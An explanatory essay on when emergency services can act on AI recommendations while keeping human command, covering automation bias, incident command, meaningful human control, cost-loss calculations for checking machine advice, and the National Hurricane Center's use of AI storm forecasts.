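# Deferring to AI recommendations during fast-moving emergencies without losing human command

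## Deference, advice and command: the basic terms

Weather services, fire brigades, flood agencies and grid operators now get much of their advice from software, and in a fast-moving emergency they may have to act on it before anyone can check it. A *decision-support tool* is software that forecasts, classifies or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. It can finish in seconds an analysis that would take specialists hours, so refusing its good advice can lead to deaths. But if the people in charge accept advice without reading it, they may no longer be deciding anything. Judging whether an organisation can act at the software's speed and still keep people in charge requires both evidence about the tools and their users and an understanding of what "deference", "command" and "control" mean.

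Suppose an officer is on duty in a county flood-control room at 3 a.m. A river model using gauge and radar data predicts that water will come over a levee in 50 minutes, and the software recommends evacuating the 900 homes behind it. Those 50 minutes are the *lead time*, the time between a warning and the predicted harm. Evacuation takes 35 minutes, so the officer has 15 minutes to accept or refuse the recommendation. The *official forecast*, which the national river agency issues under its own name after its forecasters have weighed the models, is five hours old and predicts that the river will stay within its banks. A hydrologist could rerun the model with fresh rainfall data, but that would take 40 minutes.

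*Deference* is acting on a recommendation because of its source, without judging its content for oneself. The officer defers if she orders the evacuation because the software recommended it, without judging for herself whether the water will top the levee. *Under-reliance* is ignoring or overriding machine advice that is better than one's own judgement, as she would if she stuck with the older forecast when the model was the better guide. *Automation bias*, the opposite failing, is relying on automated output instead of looking for or heeding evidence that contradicts it. It can produce a *commission error* (doing something wrong because the machine advised it) or an *omission error* (failing to act because the machine gave no warning).

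*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. The paper accepts that this can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that they cannot verify, or could verify only after an unreasonably long time. Human intervention might then even be undesirable. The paper objects to following a machine's output when one has already weighed evidence that it is wrong. In the control room, an old forecast is weak evidence against a model with fresher data. A levee patrol's report that the water is two metres below the crest and falling would be much stronger evidence, and an officer who dismissed it to follow the model would be deferring in the way the paper objects to.

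People also defer for reasons that have little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. A duty officer who expects an inquiry whenever she rejects a model's recommendation, but never when she accepts one, has the same incentive to defer even if she doubts the model.

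### Facts, actions and aims

A person can defer to an AI on what is happening, what to do about it, or which harms matter most. In a flood, the prediction that the river will top the levee in 50 minutes is a claim about facts, and evacuating the homes is an action. Whether to flood farmland upstream to spare a housing estate is a question about aims, which people can't settle by measuring the water level.

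The officer can defer on the facts without deferring on the aims, because trust in each needs different grounds. Hydrologists can compare a model's past forecasts with the levels that the gauges later recorded, and a good record justifies trust in its next forecast of the water level. But no gauge reading could show that the software ranks farmland and housing correctly. The officer's authority to rank them comes from her office, and from the public bodies that gave her the office and can take it away, not from her skill at prediction.

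The same facts can also support opposite actions. Suppose the model gives a 30 per cent chance of overtopping. One officer considers a flood with people still at home ten times as bad as evacuating. The expected harm of staying is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1 for evacuating, so the officer evacuates. A colleague who worries more about moving frail residents at night considers the flood only twice as bad. The expected harm of staying is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so he leaves people where they are. Assuming that evacuating prevents all of the flood's harm to residents, the rule is to evacuate when the probability of the flood is greater than the harm of evacuating divided by the harm of the flood. People have to judge that ratio, because the model provides only the probability.

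In practice, facts and aims are harder to separate, because a recommended action usually has aims built into it. If the software recommends opening the northern gate, somebody has already decided how much a flooded field counts against a flooded street, and an officer who accepts the recommendation accepts that weighting too, probably without noticing. Even a simple alarm involves a weighting, because whoever chose the probability at which it sounds also chose how many false alarms to accept for each missed flood. An organisation that wants to defer on facts but keep control of its aims therefore has to prepare beforehand, either by having the tool display probabilities and consequences separately or by setting the weights itself.

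### Command as emergency services practise it

*Command* is a named person's recognised authority to set aims and to order or forbid actions, together with responsibility for the result. American emergency services organise it through the Incident Command System, a common structure for managing incidents from house fires to hurricanes. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the main rules.

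The organisation with primary responsibility for an incident designates an incident commander, who sets objectives that should be specific and measurable. For the flood, an objective might be to have everyone out of the 900 homes by 3.50. Staff then choose strategies and tactics, issue assignments, and document the results so that they can correct the next round of objectives. As the incident grows, the commander adds units and supervisors. FEMA's guideline for the optimal ratio is one supervisor to five subordinates. Each person reports to a single supervisor, a rule called unity of command that is meant to prevent conflicting instructions. When a new commander takes over, the outgoing one briefs them on everything needed to continue safely. If the levee runs along a county boundary, the two counties can form a unified command, in which each agency keeps its own authority and accountability.

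Commanders in this system already defer a lot. The officer in the flood room keeps control of the objectives but delegates tasks, so she does not recalculate her hydrologist's figures or tell bus drivers how to drive. A tool that forecasts water levels fits fairly easily into this arrangement because its role is similar to the hydrologist's. A tool that sends instructions straight to the crews is harder to fit in, because it would give crew leaders a second source of orders, one that could not be held accountable for the outcome. FEMA also says that crews and equipment should deploy only when the appropriate authorities request them through established procedures. Software that dispatched buses without going through the commander would break that rule, unless she had already established that its dispatches counted as her own.

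### Who acts if nobody answers

Organisations can connect a person and a machine in four main ways. The practical difference between them is what happens when an officer does nothing because she is busy or has not seen the screen.

| Arrangement | In the flood room | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | The screen shows the forecast water level | Nothing happens |
| The machine recommends and a person approves | The software drafts an evacuation order and holds it for her approval | Residents stay at home |
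| The machine acts unless a person vetoes | The software sends the order after five minutes unless she stops it | The evacuation begins |
| The machine acts alone | A floodgate closes when the river passes a set height | The gate closes |

The five minutes in the third row are a *veto window*, the period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. The set height in the fourth row is a *trigger*, a threshold that planners choose in advance for starting an agreed action. A machine that acts alone, or that acts unless someone objects, needs *pre-authorisation*, which is permission given before the emergency for an action to go ahead under stated conditions. Moving from approval to veto means that the action goes ahead if the officer doesn't respond, even though the officer's screen and job title stay the same. Whether approval or veto is safer depends on whether a needless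 evacuation would do more harm than a missed one, which is again a question about aims.

Scales of this kind began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Murky water and signal delays made the vehicles hard to steer by hand, and nobody could yet build one that worked unaided, so engineers needed a way to describe the options in between. The scale has ten levels, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything. In the version that later researchers usually reproduce, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 5 only if the person approves, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out.

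A single number doesn't show which parts of the job the machine has taken over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. The flood room might automate the gauges and the forecast almost completely and leave the choice of action to the officer, which is roughly the line between deferring on facts and deferring on actions. This division also helps with a common complaint about the ten-level scale, that it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Automatic gauges save the officer time without taking away anything she would want to keep.

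### Meaningful human control and effective oversight

A person can formally hold command and have no influence on what happens. *Meaningful human control* means that a person has enough understanding, power and time to change what happens. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, for civil machines as well as military ones. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

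Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under a potent drug fails the first requirement, and someone under psychological manipulation fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the process include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions.

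*Tracking* requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and human moral reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly failed this test because it was responding to snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A flood tool must also respond to the commander's aims. If the commander decides that the hospital comes before the farmland, the recommended gate settings must change.

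*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for its effects. Suppose the model's programmers know that it fails when debris blocks a bridge, but assume that the duty officer will catch such cases. The officer accepts that the decision is hers but believes the model handles debris. Everyone has acted in good faith, but the condition isn't met because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

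Control in this sense can be exercised before the moment of action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which pilots defer to by default in a split-second emergency but can override. Part of the pilot's responsibility is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision because of that failure. If he was not at fault, the designers or others involved earlier may be responsible.

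The account is too permissive for emergency command in one respect: it does not specify whose reasons the system must track, so a designer's or a legislator's may be enough. A flood tool that followed its manufacturer's priorities over the county's could meet its standard even though the incident commander would not be in command.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, as can a job so dull that no normal person could concentrate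 on it. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests. The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility.

Sterz and colleagues treat all this as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting. That is a large gap in emergencies, where the officer never knows as much as she would like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, on the view that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely, even if no interface can rule out bad ones.

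### An officer who approves everything in two seconds

Suppose the officer receives 60 recommendations in one night and approves each within two seconds. Her speed alone does not mean she fails the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real, self-controlled decision when a factory overseer sees a robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. The officer may also have causal power, provided that her refusal would stop the order from going out. If the software ignored refusals, or the time for a veto ran out before she could reach the button, she would have only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

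She most likely lacks epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues warn that a few seconds to react may not allow sufficient knowledge, and two seconds is hardly enough to read an evacuation order, let alone compare it with the gauges. The factory overseer could see the danger and knew the remedy in advance. The officer could be in a similar position if each recommendation depended on one gauge and one trigger level that she had studied before the flood, since comparing two numbers takes about two seconds. But she would also have to refuse whenever the numbers did not match, because an officer who would approve any recommendation is not checking anything. If she approves because every refusal means filing a report, her intentions are also in doubt.

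An officer who approves an AI recommendation without checking it is not necessarily at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss evidence that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving each target generated by the Lavender software. They argue that, to the extent that operators had no time to verify anything, the resulting errors were wrongful use or misuse of the tool rather than automation bias. The people who set the pace are responsible for it. The pace may also affect how overseers see their own role. In a drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. These perceptions can be wrong, but an officer who feels that her approval changes nothing has little reason to check a recommendation carefully.

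Applying the tracking and tracing conditions can lead to a different conclusion about the same night. The officer's approvals add nothing to tracking, because she would have given them whatever the river did. The flood operation as a whole might still meet both conditions if the software responds to the river and to priorities the county set, and if a flood manager who understood the model's limits authorised its use in advance and accepts responsibility for it. The flood manager would then be the person in control, having exercised that control weeks earlier. The county could reasonably run its evacuations that way, but it could not also count the officer's 60 approvals as a safeguard or name her afterwards as the person who decided.

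## When following the machine beats checking it

The flood-room officer's evacuation rule assumed that evacuation spares residents all of the flood's harm. Real evacuations rarely do, because some people won't leave and others are still on the road when the water comes. The more general *cost-loss rule* is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids.

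The rule comes from comparing the expected harm of doing nothing with that of evacuating. The flood has probability p and does harm L if nobody leaves. Evacuating does harm C but avoids A, a part of L, if the flood comes. If the officer does nothing, the expected harm is p × L. If she evacuates, it is C + p × (L − A), because evacuating always does harm C and the flood can still do the harm that evacuating doesn't avoid. Evacuating is better when p × A is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/A.

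Suppose the county scores a flood with everyone at home as 100 units of harm and the evacuation itself as 10, and expects an evacuation that starts now to avoid 80 of the flood's 100 units. The threshold for evacuating is then a flood probability of 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. If the model gives a 20 per cent chance of a flood, the officer should evacuate, because the expected harm is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, against 20 for staying. If she waits until an evacuation would avoid only 40 units, the threshold doubles to 25 per cent. With the same forecast, staying is now the better choice, but the expected harm is 20 instead of the 14 from evacuating earlier.

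A better model would improve the 20 per cent figure, but people would still have to judge the scores of 10 and 100, for instance by deciding whether lost wages count as harm. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) treats a cost-loss ratio of one to ten as typical for users of weather warnings.

### What a human check is worth

The officer may doubt the 20 per cent and want someone to check it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sorts the results of human review into four kinds: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Corrections are the benefit of a check and needless changes are a cost, as is the time it takes. Its value is therefore:

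(machine error rate × share of errors caught × harm) − (rate of correct advice × share wrongly overridden × harm) − cost of delay

Suppose that a mistake does 100 units of harm whoever makes it, and that the reviewer catches 40 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct advice. (These figures are invented; experiments on automation bias provide measured ones.)

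| Machine error rate | Gain from errors caught | Loss from wrong overrides | Value before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 2.85 | −0.85 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

When 5 per cent of the machine's recommendations are wrong, checking them does net harm even if it takes no time. The reviewer is 13 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so her mistaken overrides do more harm than her correct ones prevent. When 20 per cent are wrong, the check does net good as long as the delay causes less than 5.6 units of harm.

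Without delay, the check breaks even at an error rate of 3/43, or about 7 per cent. This is the share of correct advice the reviewer wrongly overrides, divided by the sum of that share and the share of errors she catches. A delay that causes a loss of 5 units raises the break-even rate to about 19 per cent. A more careful reviewer lowers it. If she overrode only on strong direct evidence, such as a patrol's report that the water was well below the levee's crest, she might wrongly override 0.5 per cent of correct advice while still catching 40 per cent of errors. A check without delay would then be worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.2 per cent.

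An average error rate can also hide which recommendations are worth checking. Suppose the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall but marks a tenth of its recommendations as uncertain, and those are wrong 32 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for the rest. For 100 recommendations, checking them all loses 85 units, while checking only the ten uncertain ones gains about 108. Lonkar proposes sending uncertain cases to reviewers in this way for financial documents, with limits based on how many cases reviewers can handle. This works only if the recommendations the tool marks as uncertain are in fact wrong more often than the rest.

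Sometimes nobody has time to check even the uncertain cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, recommends human approval only when a competent reviewer has enough time to review the decision. Otherwise, the machine should act within limits that people set beforehand.

### Choosing between the person and the machine

An organisation can give the whole judgement to either a person or the machine, instead of having a person check the machine. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers an expected-value test for choosing between them. The test requires estimates of how likely each is to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how much good or harm right and wrong decisions would do, and how likely a failure is to begin with.

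Whether to follow the machine can depend on how common the danger is. Suppose a watchman misses 20 per cent of leaks in a levee and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound stretches, while a sensor system misses 5 per cent and raises a false alarm on 4 per cent. A missed leak counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 10. In a dry week, when 1 per cent of stretches leak, the expected loss per stretch is 0.30 with the watchman and 0.45 with the sensors. In a storm, when 10 per cent leak, it is 2.09 with the watchman and 0.86 with the sensors. With these error rates, the sensors become the better choice once about 2 per cent of stretches leak.

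Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed a case in which the better choice changes within seconds. If an engine fails during take-off, the standard rule is that the pilot stops on the runway if the plane is below a speed called V1. At or above V1, the pilot continues the take-off and then makes an emergency landing. Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that crews have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow down.

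*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) models a pilot's response to an alert during take-off and compares the expected losses at four moments. The alert may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. A mistake can lead to an unnecessary stop, an emergency landing after a take-off that should have been aborted, or braking too late and running off the end of the runway.

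| When the alert sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even allowing for delay and error |
| Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still stop in time | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the automated system can start stopping in time | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither can | The automated system |

In the last row, the right action is to keep going, and the danger is that the pilot will hesitate and then brake. In the original paper, Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

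A better display can narrow the gap. An "engine failure" warning means the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and go if it is above, so he has to interpret the warning under time pressure. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found that a plain "Go" or "Abort" message worked better. In the model, such a message makes the pilot's expected loss equal to the machine's even in the last row. In a flight-simulator experiment, though, some aircraft still overran the runway when pilots had full authority, and none did when the computer could take over. A pilot who obeys "Go" within a second also has little time to judge the engine himself, so he is deferring to the machine even though he keeps the authority to decide.

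### Objections to handing over authority

Computers fail, and Inagaki accepts that watching for a wrongful takeover gives the operator one more job. Many people also hold that humans should keep final authority over automation. Inagaki counters this principle with the engineer William Rouse's observation that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to switch the automation on. In others, this arrangement worked less well when the workload changed abruptly, and tired participants often failed to switch the automation on when they should have.

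Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the case for takeover in cars. A collision warning works only if the computer recognises the danger and notices that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response. If the computer does its part correctly 90 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of drivers heed warnings, a warning prevents 54 per cent of crashes and automatic braking prevents 90 per cent. But automatic braking does more damage when the computer misreads a clear road, because needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is a nuisance. Automatic earthquake alerts involve the same trade-off.

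People may also resist a machine that is right. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. They propose letting the driver override the block by steering harder, which is somewhat less safe because mistaken drivers can steer harder too. If the conjecture holds for emergency services, commanders would tolerate software that sends an overdue warning more easily than software that cancels their orders.

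Handing over authority also raises the question of who answers for the result. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports Pritchett's argument that current aviation rules leave a gap between authority and responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that formal authority is a poor reason to hold an operator responsible if she had too little time to use it. An organisation that lets software act in such cases therefore needs to name the person who authorised it to do so.

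### Why rare disasters are hard to calculate

These calculations assume that someone knows the error rates, the person's errors are independent of the machine's, conditions resemble those of the tests, and the harms are similar in size. All four assumptions are less likely to hold in rare, extreme events.

A tool with error rate q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of getting n cases in a row right, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends roughly that many clean audits before anyone claims that a task needs no review. In its own test, 140 clean briefs showed only that the error rate was below 2.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a flood tool is below the 7 per cent break-even rate would take about 43 clean cases. If the river threatens the levee once every five years, collecting them would take more than two centuries. Data from other rivers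 would help if those rivers behave similarly, but repeated forecasts of one storm are not independent cases.

Error rates can also change without anyone noticing. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that sometimes became less reliable without warning. They were less likely to report a small drop when the aid started at 90 per cent reliability than when it started at 75 per cent. In the worked example, a rise in errors from 5 to 10 per cent would make a harmful check useful.

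The share of errors a reviewer catches isn't fixed either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that it depends on how common the errors are, as well as on workload, incentives and the information that comes with the output. If a reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors from a poor tool but only 20 per cent from a better one, because she has stopped expecting them, the break-even error rate rises from 7 to 13 per cent. A county that replaces its model therefore has to measure its reviewers again.

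A person's check is not independent of the machine when both rely on the same evidence. If debris jams a river gauge that the model uses, an officer who checks the model against that gauge will find that they agree. If she catches only 10 per cent of such errors, the check breaks even at about 23 per cent. Extreme floods make shared mistakes more likely, because they can destroy gauges and because neither the officer's experience nor the model's data includes many of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and planting faults to measure how many they catch. Planted faults will overstate the catch rate if real failures mislead the reviewer too.

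#### Error rates beyond the usual conditions

Weather models show how much performance can vary on rare events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF, on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. The table shows results for HRES and one of the AI models, Aurora, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

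| Type of record | Records HRES missed | HRES record forecasts that were false alarms | Records Aurora missed | Aurora record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 65% | 73% | 29% |
| Cold | 49% | 46% | 65% | 22% |
| Wind | 62% | 62% | 90% | 36% |

Training that rewards a small average error pushes AI models towards the middle of the possible outcomes, so they forecast records too rarely. How they compare with HRES depends on the score. A score that covers only cases where a record was broken favours HRES, because it leaves out false alarms. It would also reward a forecaster for exaggerating, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Another score, which penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, generally favours the AI models at longer lead times.

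The cost-loss rule shows which model suits a particular user. For every 100 heat records, HRES forecast a record 152 times and missed 47, while Aurora forecast one 38 times and missed 73. Suppose the user acts on every forecast of a record and acting prevents the whole loss. Following HRES is then better than following Aurora if acting costs less than about 23 per cent of the loss, and worse if it costs more. If acting costs half the loss, following HRES is worse than never acting. But Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, so a user who wants fewer misses could use Aurora and act at a lower forecast temperature.

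Newer AI systems produce many forecasts at once, which gives the probabilities needed for the cost-loss rule. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four of these systems beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) likewise found that AI systems missed far fewer heat records, though it did not rule out limits on their ability to forecast beyond their training data. These results are good evidence that AI doesn't always fail on unprecedented weather, but they don't provide an error rate for wind or floods. Similarly, AI models' success with hurricane tracks doesn't establish their error rate for hurricane intensity. Van Velthoven and colleagues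 also found that changing the reference data could reverse the ranking of older AI and physics-based models.

#### When one mistake is much worse than another

The earlier calculation gave every mistake the same harm, but a needless evacuation might do 10 units of harm and a flood with people at home 100. When the software recommends evacuating, catching an error prevents 10 units of harm, while overriding a correct recommendation causes 100. With the same reviewer, checking reduces harm only if more than 43 per cent of evacuation recommendations are wrong. When the software recommends staying, the harms are reversed and the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent. If both kinds of recommendation are wrong equally often, the officer has much more reason to question advice to stay than advice to leave.

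Rare events complicate this because most alarms for them may be false. If 65 per cent of evacuation recommendations were wrong, as with HRES's forecasts of record heat, a check would gain 2.6 units and lose 1.05. It would be worthwhile only if the delay caused a loss of less than 1.55 units, which is very little when a flood causes a loss of 100.

Average loss may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Stephenson models a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the system raises a false alarm on 8 per cent of safe days, but a rate of 23 per cent best limits the loss in an unusually bad month. By his formulas, the higher rate raises the share of hazards caught from about 47 to 75 per cent, but it also raises the average monthly loss from 0.81 to 0.99, almost as much as the 1.0 from never acting.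 As hazards become extremely rare, warnings reduce the average loss only if they are much rarer than the hazards, which leaves most disasters without a warning. A county that wants protection from the worst years therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept.

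## How AI forecasts enter the official hurricane forecast

After each hurricane season, the US National Hurricane Center in Miami publishes the errors of its own forecasts beside those of the models its forecasters consulted. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of Atlantic storms up to four days ahead more accurately than the Center did, and it remained more accurate overall in 2026. The Center's forecasters therefore have to decide how closely to follow a model that usually predicts storm paths better than they do.

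### Six hours from observation to warning

The forecasters work in six-hour cycles that begin at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. UTC. In the noon cycle, a forecaster first works out where the storm's centre is, how it is moving and how strong its winds are. Satellites provide estimates, and aircraft sometimes fly into the storm to measure it. During Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, an Air Force Reserve crew dropped an instrument into the storm and found winds of 76 knots (about 140 km/h) near the surface. The National Hurricane Center upgraded Isaias to a hurricane based on that reading, according to its *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026).

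The forecaster then consults the *guidance*, the output of more than a dozen models. Some of it is out of date by the time she needs it. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the GFS, the main American global model, whose noon run finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast is due. Software therefore shifts the 6 a.m. run so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and strength at noon. Other software combines the models into a consensus. The most elaborate of these programs, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct the model's usual biases.

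By 3 p.m. the forecaster has combined all this into the official forecast, which gives the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. She also signs a short public discussion of her reasoning. If the storm threatens a coast, the Center issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds or a storm surge, and a warning about 36 hours before. Local officials then decide whether to order evacuations.

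AI models enter this process as guidance. According to NOAA, the Center's parent agency, the Center first used them in its routine work in 2025. In the terms used for the flood room, the machine informs, and a person writes every forecast that goes out.

### Learned models and large ensembles

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations that govern how it changes, which takes a supercomputer hours. A learned model also starts from the current state but predicts the next one from patterns in decades of past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says the two kinds of model make different types of error, which helps forecasters see the range of possible outcomes.

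DeepMind's hurricane model belongs to the WeatherNext family, which its developers described in *Nature* in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's summary of that paper, they trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The storm records matter because global data are too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds. The model still depends on physics-based forecasting for its starting snapshot of the atmosphere, which comes from the European weather centre ECMWF.

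WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. At a minute each, 1,000 forecasts would take about 17 hours on one chip or ten minutes on 100. Forecasters want that many because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere or how it will develop. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that differ slightly to represent this uncertainty. Forecasters estimate the probability of an event from the share of those forecasts in which it happens. Google DeepMind ran ensembles of 50 forecasts in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

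The larger number helps most with rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1 per cent chance of striking a particular city as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of 50 members will show it. With 1,000 members, about ten should show it, and the chance that none will is less than one in 20,000. These figures assume that the model gives the storm the right probability. If it systematically underestimates strong winds, all 1,000 members will have the same bias, and a user who applies the cost-loss rule to their probability will act too late.

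The *Nature* paper tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. For track, intensity and the extent of the winds, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that its average track error at five days was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The intensity results surprised scientists, who had thought that a model needed a much finer grid than WeatherNext's 28 km. They still don't know why it does so well without one.

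### The record in 2025 and 2026

Tests on past storms can overstate a model's accuracy because its developers already know what happened. The 2025 season was a stricter test, with forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome. The table gives average track errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), for cases in which both the Center and DeepMind made a forecast.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
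|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the Center in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours, but from 24 to 72 hours its errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller than the Center's. The gap looks slight on the Center's skill scale, which measures improvement over a simple baseline that ignores the current weather. At 72 hours, when the baseline's error was 293.5 miles, the official forecast scores 72 per cent and DeepMind 77. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind led from 48 hours onwards, by 27 per cent at 96 hours.

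The comparison covers only guidance that was ready before the official forecast went out, so forecasters could have reduced their average error by copying DeepMind's track.

The results were different for intensity, the storm's maximum sustained wind. In the Atlantic, DeepMind was more accurate than the official forecast at 36, 48 and 60 hours, by less than one knot each time. It tied at 72 hours and was less accurate at the other four lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight, by up to 2.7 knots. These figures don't support some accounts of the season, which credit DeepMind with beating the Center on intensity at most lead times.

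The 72-hour Atlantic comparison has 103 forecasts, but they come from at most 11 named storms, so they are not independent cases. The evaluators are not entirely independent either, since Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored the *Nature* paper. But they ranked their own employer's forecast below the AI model's, and anyone can check the errors against the storms' recorded paths.

Results were similar in the second season. Local 10, a Miami television station, reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30 per cent smaller than the Center's at five days. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the Center's, and HCCA's were more accurate than both. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the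 Center and another co-author of the *Nature* paper. On 16 October, Lowry reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that DeepMind was still ahead on track in both oceans.

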